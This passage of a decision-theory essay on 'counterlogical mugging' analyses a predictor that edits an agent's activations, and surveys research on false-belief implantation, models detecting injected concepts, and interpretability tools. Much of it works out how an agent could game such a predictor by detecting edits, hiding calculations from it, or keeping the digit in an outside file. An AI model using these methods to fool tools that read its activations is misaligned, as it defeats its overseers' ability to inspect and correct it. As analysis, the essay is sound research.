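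Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came closer to making a model suppose a fact on demand. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact before it in a special tag, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. They also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were much more common when the original model read a false fact, but the trained model treated false facts much like true ones. Egregiously false facts still held up poorly when a user pushed back.

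Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on one false fact at a time made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. Their shared model kept most of this ability. Both kinds of training also change the weights, so a predictor that used either would learn what a modified agent does, although the bet concerns the original agent.

### Whether the network notices

A network might also detect that it has been edited and respond to that. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by injecting concepts into Claude models. The vector for "bread", for example, is the model's activations for "Tell me about bread" minus its average activations for the same prompt with other words. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added one of these vectors to their activations in some trials, and asked whether they noticed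 anything.

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary production models reported none. Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were much larger, and then only 9 in 100. A predictor would presumably not warn the agent about an injection. When Lindsey also gave no warning and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injection.

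In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply. The model usually described the word as an accident, but it tended to describe the word as intended if Lindsey also injected the matching concept into the activations before the reply. An edit may therefore be harder for the network to detect if it changes both the result and the network's record of how it reached that result.

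Later work suggests that models can detect an injection but often can't identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. Models often reported these as injections, and could not reliably tell the two apart even when given both options. They may be detecting that something is unusual, whatever its source.

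A model that reports no edit to its activations may still have detected one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma3-27B to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress a default answer of "no". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found signs of detection inside a Qwen model whose answers denied any injection. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%. Models can also react to an edit without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic, but the model sometimes recovered partway through its answer.

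If an agent in counterlogical mugging notices that something is wrong, it might become cautious and refuse to pay. The predictor would then withhold the 2 dollars, even if the agent would have paid had its own routine returned 0. The patched run would have shown what the agent does when its digit is 0 and its state also looks abnormal. However, none of these experiments patched in a digit. They mostly added foreign concepts at strengths chosen to make detection likely, and a natural state from another run may be much harder to notice.

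A predictor could partly check for this with a sham edit. It would take a digit that really is 0 and patch in the state from another position in pi where the digit is also 0. The agent's decision should stay the same, so any change must come from the patching itself. But the real edit also creates a mismatch between n and the digit, which the sham does not. An agent could discover this mismatch by recalculating the digit, without any insight into its own activations. If the bet is about what the agent would do if only its routine had gone wrong, then discovering the error is part of the right answer. If the bet is about what the agent would do if the digit of pi had been different, there would have been no error to discover.

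## Whether a predictor built on rough extraction rewards gaming

So far the predictor's mistakes have been accidental. But in counterlogical mugging, money depends on what the edited copy of an agent does, so the agent or its builder has a reason to look for errors in the edit. If the predictor overwrites only the uses of a digit that it finds, the agent can profit from the ones it misses.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

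*Doubts about Updatelessness* illustrates this with two agents, A and B, that each take their beliefs from a universal inductor. Both agents know that the digit in the bet is 1. Most of the wealth in A's market belongs to traders that calculate pi in ways too obscure for the predictor to recognise, while most of the wealth in B's market belongs to traders whose calculations the predictor finds and changes.

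The predictor runs a copy of each agent, makes the digit come out as 0 wherever it can, and asks for a dollar. B's copy now believes the digit is 0, so it expects to lose a dollar by paying, and refuses. A's copy still calculates 1, so it recognises that the scenario is counterlogical and pays. The predictor then gives the real A 2 dollars and the real B nothing.

When the digit is 0, the predictor makes a real request, and both agents calculate the 0 and refuse. If half of the digits are 1, A averages 0.5 × 2 = 1 dollar per bet without ever paying real money, and B averages nothing. An agent that always pays, as UDT recommends, averages only 0.5 dollars.

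The always-paying agent loses nothing from the rough edit. Its choice ignores the digit, so its copy pays no matter which calculations the predictor changes. But the predictor is supposed to reward agents that would really pay, and it cannot distinguish this agent from A.

### Recognising the edit

A has its advantage by luck, but an agent could arrange it deliberately. According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, an agent that knows both the digit and how the predictor will alter its beliefs should modify itself to pay exactly when its beliefs show signs of that alteration.

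This follows from the payoffs. The agent's answer matters in only two situations: an edited run, when the digit is 1, and a real request, when the digit is 0. Paying in an edited run earns 2 dollars, and paying a real request costs 1. If the agent can't tell the two situations apart, it has to give the same answer in both, and paying averages 0.5 dollars. If it can tell them apart, it pays only in the edited run and averages 1 dollar.

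The essay does not consider unreliable detection, but it is easy to add. Suppose the agent notices a fraction t of edits and wrongly suspects an edit in a fraction f of real requests. Paying only when it suspects an edit is worth

0.5 × 2t − 0.5 × f = t − 0.5f.

This is better than always paying if t is greater than 0.5 + 0.5f. An agent that never raises a false alarm therefore has to notice more than half of the edits. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed about 20% of injected concepts, and an agent that did no better with digits would earn more by always paying.

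An agent can also detect an edit by recalculating the digit. If the agent uses several methods, any that the predictor missed will give a different digit from the rest. If the predictor has a 90% chance of finding each method, independently of the others, it will miss at least one of seven about 52% of the time, which is just enough to make gaming the better policy. If the chance is 99%, the agent needs 69 methods for gaming to be better. Assuming independence favours the agent, since a predictor that recognises one way of calculating pi will probably recognise similar ones.

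### What the edit leaves alone

The same essay's example of two bits is a milder case of this. Looking at a bit that matched the digit in the bet 75% of the time raised the value of the bet from 0.5 to 0.625 dollars, provided the predictor left that bit alone. More generally, if the bit matches with probability r, the policy of paying only after seeing a 1 is worth

0.5 × [2r − (1 − r)] = 1.5r − 0.5.

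When r is greater than two thirds, this is better than always paying. When r is 1, it earns 1 dollar, the same as agent A, whose hidden calculation is a perfectly reliable bit that the predictor did not change. A predictor therefore has to find rough estimates of the digit as well as exact copies, because an estimate elsewhere in the network is worth using if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

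Looking at the bit can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose the predictor knows how the bits are related and, when it supposes that the digit is 0, draws a new value for the first bit to match. The copy then sees a 1 only 25% of the time, and the policy is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125 dollars. If the predictor always sets the first bit to 0, the copy never pays, and the agent loses 0.125 dollars on average. An agent unsure whether the predictor leaves the bit alone or draws a new value should use the bit only if it is more than 75% sure that the predictor leaves it alone.

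For these calculations, the agent needs to know what its copy will observe, how its policy will make the copy respond, and what the predictor will do with the response. It doesn't have to consider the welfare of anyone in a world where pi is different. This is why *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes the agent as controlling the predictor's computation. That description also makes the problem easier for FDT to handle, because a graph of the problem needs only an arrow from the agent's policy to the edited run and another from the edited run to the payment. It doesn't have to show how arithmetic would change. However, the graph describes one predictor's procedure, and a different procedure would make a different policy best, which is a disadvantage for the original proposal.

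### Whether the bet is fair

*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair because the predictor rewards how an agent thinks rather than what it does. Decision theorists often call a problem fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do, however it decides. A bet that paid only agents whose code was in alphabetical order would be unfair, so doing badly on it would not count against a decision theory.

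Two-boxers sometimes make a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem. The usual reply is that the predictor there responds only to the choice, and would fill the box for anyone who takes one box, whatever their reason. That reply doesn't work here, because A and B give the same answers whenever nobody is editing them, but the predictor pays them differently depending on where they do their arithmetic.

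If the edit defines the counterfactual, then A and B do behave differently, because one pays in the edited run and the other doesn't, and the bet is fair by definition. But "what the agent would do if the digit were 0" then depends on which calculations a particular predictor can recognise, and a better predictor would reach the opposite answer about A without any change in A.

The predictor could also make the bet fair by telling the copy that the digit is 0 instead of editing anything. Both copies would know this was false, and pay. A and B would get the same 2 dollars, as would every other agent that can calculate the digit and reasons this way. So a fair procedure can be even easier to game than an unfair one. Calling the bet unfair may excuse a decision theory that does badly, but it doesn't help an agent that has to face the predictor anyway.

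### Examining the agent before it adapts

The plan to recognise the edit works only if the predictor runs the agent as it is after the agent has modified itself. If the predictor started its run earlier, it would conclude that if the digit were 0, the agent would discover this before the bet began and modify itself to refuse. The real agent, for which the digit is 1, would then get nothing, however well it had prepared.

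This removes the benefit of adapting late, but a sincere agent that would have decided to pay only after learning about the predictor might also get nothing. To be safe, an agent must decide to pay before it calculates the digit, which brings back policy selection and the question of how early an agent can choose sensibly.

Examining an agent early also doesn't help if the agent was like A from the start. A's traders did not hide their calculations in response to the predictor, so running A earlier gives the same result. A designer who expects such bets could build an agent this way, and people who copy whichever agents earn most would spread the design without knowing why it works. Training a model against a tool that reads its activations raises a similar concern, since training may favour activations that the tool misreads.

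### Agents that can work out the prediction

Knowing more than the predictor helps A, but it can hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. This happens in the earlier variant, called *agent simulates predictor*, where the agent has time to work out the prediction. Policy selection solves that variant by having the agent choose early.

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* explains why this is harder for agents that rely on proofs. Suppose the predictor fills box B if it proves, within a limited time, that the agent will take one box. The predictor uses Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The agent has much more time but uses Peano arithmetic alone.

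If the agent stopped thinking very early, it could reason that taking one box would itself create a short proof of one-boxing, which the predictor would find. It would take one box and get the million. But the agent should also be able to think for longer in other problems. It would need to find a moment at which it could prove two things:

- It is still early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do if it acts now.
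- The predictor's limited search doesn't reach false conclusions, so waiting cannot win the contents of both boxes.

A limited version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any such moment exists. Logical inductors have better prospects, because they can learn from experience to trust a reasoner that uses stronger axioms, as long as it answers a limited range of questions.

An agent with more computing power could also work out the prediction and do the opposite. Another commenter describes these as ways of forming and cutting logical links. An agent links its choice to a result when it calculates that result and acts on it, and cuts the link to a prediction when it acts to make the prediction false. A good policy would keep links that help, such as the one with a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, and cut links that an opponent could use. Agent A has in effect cut the link between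 the edited digit and its choice, and kept the link between its choice and the payment.

Whether an agent gains from being hard to analyse depends on what the predictor does when it fails to understand the agent. In agent simulates predictor, the predictor leaves the box empty unless it can establish that the agent will take one box, so the agent has a reason to be easy to analyse. A predictor in counterlogical mugging could follow a similar rule and pay only agents whose use of the digit it has traced completely. A would then have a reason to calculate the digit once, where the predictor can find it.

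But the predictor would have to know when its tracing was incomplete. It could check what the copy believes after the edit, but experiments by Steele and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough. One of their edits changed the colour that a network named without changing the decision that depended on that colour. If the predictor required complete tracing, it might also pay hardly anyone, even among agents that would have paid sincerely.

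### What a stronger predictor can fix

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two games that help separate faults in the predictor from faults in the agent. In both, the agent takes either 5 or 10, and can also earn a much larger reward depending on what the predictor expects it to do.

In the simpler game, the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and gives the reward if it expects the agent to take the 5. The agent learns from random trials that the predictor can't foresee. These trials mislead the agent as they do in Newcomb's problem, so it settles on the 10 and misses the reward. A much stronger predictor would foresee the trials, so the agent would learn that taking the 5 brings the reward.

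In the other game, the predictor is much stronger than the agent, but the agent knows a random bit that the predictor does not. When the bit is 1, the agent gets the reward if the predictor expects the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. The predictor knows exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value for the bit, so the agent has no prediction errors to exploit. The best policy is to take the 10 when the bit is 1 and the 5 when it is 0.

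An agent that updates on the bit still fails. When the bit is 0, it has nothing to gain from the prediction, so it takes the 10. When the bit is 1, it would like the predictor to expect a 5, but by then it can't control what it would have done with a 0. It takes the 10 either way and gets no reward. The essay compares this to keeping secrets. Someone who wants to be able to hide a secret later may need to be evasive now, when they have nothing to hide, and accept the social consequences.

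A better predictor therefore removes the opportunity for gaming, but it doesn't make the agent choose well. The agent also has to choose its policy as if it didn't know the bit, and according to the essay, nobody knows how to do this properly when the agent learned the bit by calculating it.

The bit in this game is also much easier to falsify than a digit of pi, because it is a random input that the predictor can replace where it enters the agent. A digit of pi has no single point of entry, and a very capable agent's calculations may involve so much other mathematics that no consistent replacement exists. If an agent has few ways to calculate the digit, a stronger predictor leaves it less to exploit. But if agents improve along with predictors, it is not clear which will gain the advantage.

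### Errors that nobody can foresee

An agent can game a predictor only if it can anticipate the predictor's errors. Knowing that the predictor is sometimes wrong doesn't help if the agent has no idea when or in which direction. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to formalise a similar requirement that errors be unpredictable. ARC does not discuss decision theory there, so applying the requirement to this bet extends its work.

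A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments someone gives it. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, a reasonable estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone then supplies a calculation showing that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. ARC writes the estimate as G(Y | Π), where Π is the set of arguments.

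ARC's *principle of unpredictable errors* is that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own mistakes. If it could, it should already have corrected them. ARC's first formal version includes a condition called *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

For example, after the estimator has seen only the calculation for 101, its estimate of what it will believe after also seeing the calculation for 102 should still be 90.5. A related condition requires the estimator to estimate that its errors are uncorrelated with its other estimates.

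ARC set this version aside for two reasons. First, an estimator might recognise questions about its own estimates and give the required answers, satisfying the equation "by fiat" while remaining unreasonable about everything else. Second, the conditions are hard to use for designing an estimator, because even their simplest case refers to the estimator's own code.

The next version, *accuracy*, replaces the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average over some distribution of problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

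the average of (Y − G(Y | Π)) × X is 0.

Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimate is 3c₂. The error, 2c₁, averages zero, but anyone who knows c₁ can predict it exactly, and the average of the error times c₁ is 2. For a predictor of agents, c₁ might be how obscurely an agent calculates the digit. An agent that could choose its own c₁ could also choose the error.

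ARC also rejected accuracy, partly because combining even simple estimates into one that is accurate with respect to each of them can require solving problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. ARC proved this for the standard method, linear regression, and conjectures that no efficient method exists. In another problem, estimating a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, accuracy ruled out a natural estimate and favoured one that could be negative even when the permanent could not. ARC left open how to formalise the principle and turned mainly to modelling the statistics of a network's activations.

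Even a solution might not prevent gaming. ARC's principle concerns errors that the estimator could foresee from the arguments it has, but agent A knows about a calculation that the predictor has not found. The agent can therefore entirely predict errors that look random to the predictor.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, one of ARC's proposed applications, might help more. It would flag cases where a network behaves as usual but for an unusual reason. A's copy pays, as a sincere agent's would, but it pays because it has noticed the edit. A predictor that could detect this difference could withhold the reward. However, the method depends on a good heuristic estimator, and ARC presents it only as a sketch.

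### When agents respond to being predicted

Another weakness of measuring accuracy over a fixed distribution is that agents may change in response to the predictor. Computer scientists study this under the name *strategic classification*. For example, when a bank announces a rule for granting loans, applicants change whatever the rule measures if the loan is worth the effort and expense. Some changes make an applicant more likely to repay, and others only improve the application. A bank that expects these responses can choose a rule that is hard for applicants to satisfy unless they are creditworthy.

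In counterlogical mugging, B genuinely improves by becoming an agent that pays real requests, which raises its average from 0 to 0.5 dollars. Becoming like A instead raises it to 1 dollar, so B will prefer gaming if the extra cost of hiding its calculation is less than half a dollar per bet. A predictor can deter gaming without making it impossible by raising that extra cost above half a dollar, perhaps by searching for the methods of calculation that are cheapest to hide.

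*Performative prediction* is the more general study of predictions that affect what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% is too high because it leads to extra care, and a prediction of 20% is too low because it doesn't. Training the predictor on the results makes it fluctuate around the threshold. The prediction with the smallest error is exactly 70%, at which these patients don't get the extra care they need.

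A similar cycle could occur with a predictor that edits networks. Once it learned to recognise A's method of calculating pi, agents would have a reason to use a different method, and its accuracy on earlier agents would be a poor guide to its accuracy on later ones. This problem would not arise if all the agents were built without knowledge of the predictor.

Hudson is mainly concerned with predictors that influence decisions, which matters when an agent uses a predictor or world model to find out what each of its options would lead to. Suppose that one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher predicted chance. A common rule scores the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor reports the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the better action and the expected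 score is −0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for the better action, the decision-maker never takes that action, so the false prediction goes undetected, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson proves that competition can remove this incentive. With two or more predictors, each one's score is its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. A predictor that steers the decision-maker towards a more predictable action then helps its rivals as much as itself. If the predictors know the true probabilities and the decision-maker uses a suitable rule for combining their answers, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium.

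This would be harder to apply to a false digit of pi, because the scores depend on what happens after someone acts. If the digit is 1, no bet on it can show what would have happened if it had been 0. Competing predictors could be scored on how well they forecast a particular edited run, but that would reward them for understanding the edit, regardless of how the edit relates to pi.

### How well current tools predict a model's behaviour

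How much gaming matters in practice depends on how rough extraction is. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict how it will respond to a changed prompt. They built CHIVE, a system in which one AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another and investigates the causes by editing prompts.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that defined a function called "randomNum" with parameters "max" and "min". It gave the function's range as 2 to 9, although the function's arithmetic produced values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the error.

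Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some tests it could also use one of three tools:

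- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which translates activations into written descriptions
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active at each position in the text.

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. The tools usually described both the edited feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

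This is evidence against a predictor that only *reads* activations. It doesn't test the proposal itself, because Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor use patching or steering. They reasoned that intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. That is encouraging for using patching to predict responses to ordinary changes, but a predictor first has to decide what to patch, and reading tools are one way to look for it. In their summary, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive and checking them with interventions where possible.

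The same kinds of tools have done better elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that AI agents with natural-language autoencoders outperformed others at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the narrow training used to create such models leaves ideas in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, and these are easy to spot. Natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. If they are right, a predictor might more easily find a hidden calculation that someone had recently trained into an agent than one that arose during ordinary training, as A's might have.

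Another of their experiments bears on whether an agent can outguess its predictor. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Neither model therefore showed any sign of private knowledge about its own reactions, which an agent might need to plan around an edit. Both models are small, though, and the experiment tested only changes to prompts.

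Extraction may also get harder as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A predictor that looked for the digit in an agent's written reasoning could miss a silent calculation. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by 2025, as described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Partial methods can be enough for many safety purposes, but a predictor that must find every use of a digit needs something closer to a complete account of the network, which neither team now treats as its main goal.

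Cammarata is less pessimistic about a complete account. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It argues that an early image model looked tangled largely because of ordinary design flaws, and that with common improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. If language models are as easy to interpret, hiding a calculation from a predictor could become hard. The predictor would still have to recognise when neurons whose individual roles it understood were together calculating pi in an unfamiliar way.

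Agents built from language models also keep information outside the network. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that these agents' failures develop over many steps and several components, while interpretability methods mostly analyse a single model. Such an agent could calculate the digit at one step, save it in a file, and read it again when the predictor asks for a dollar. Overwriting the digit in the network's activations at that last step would not change the file.
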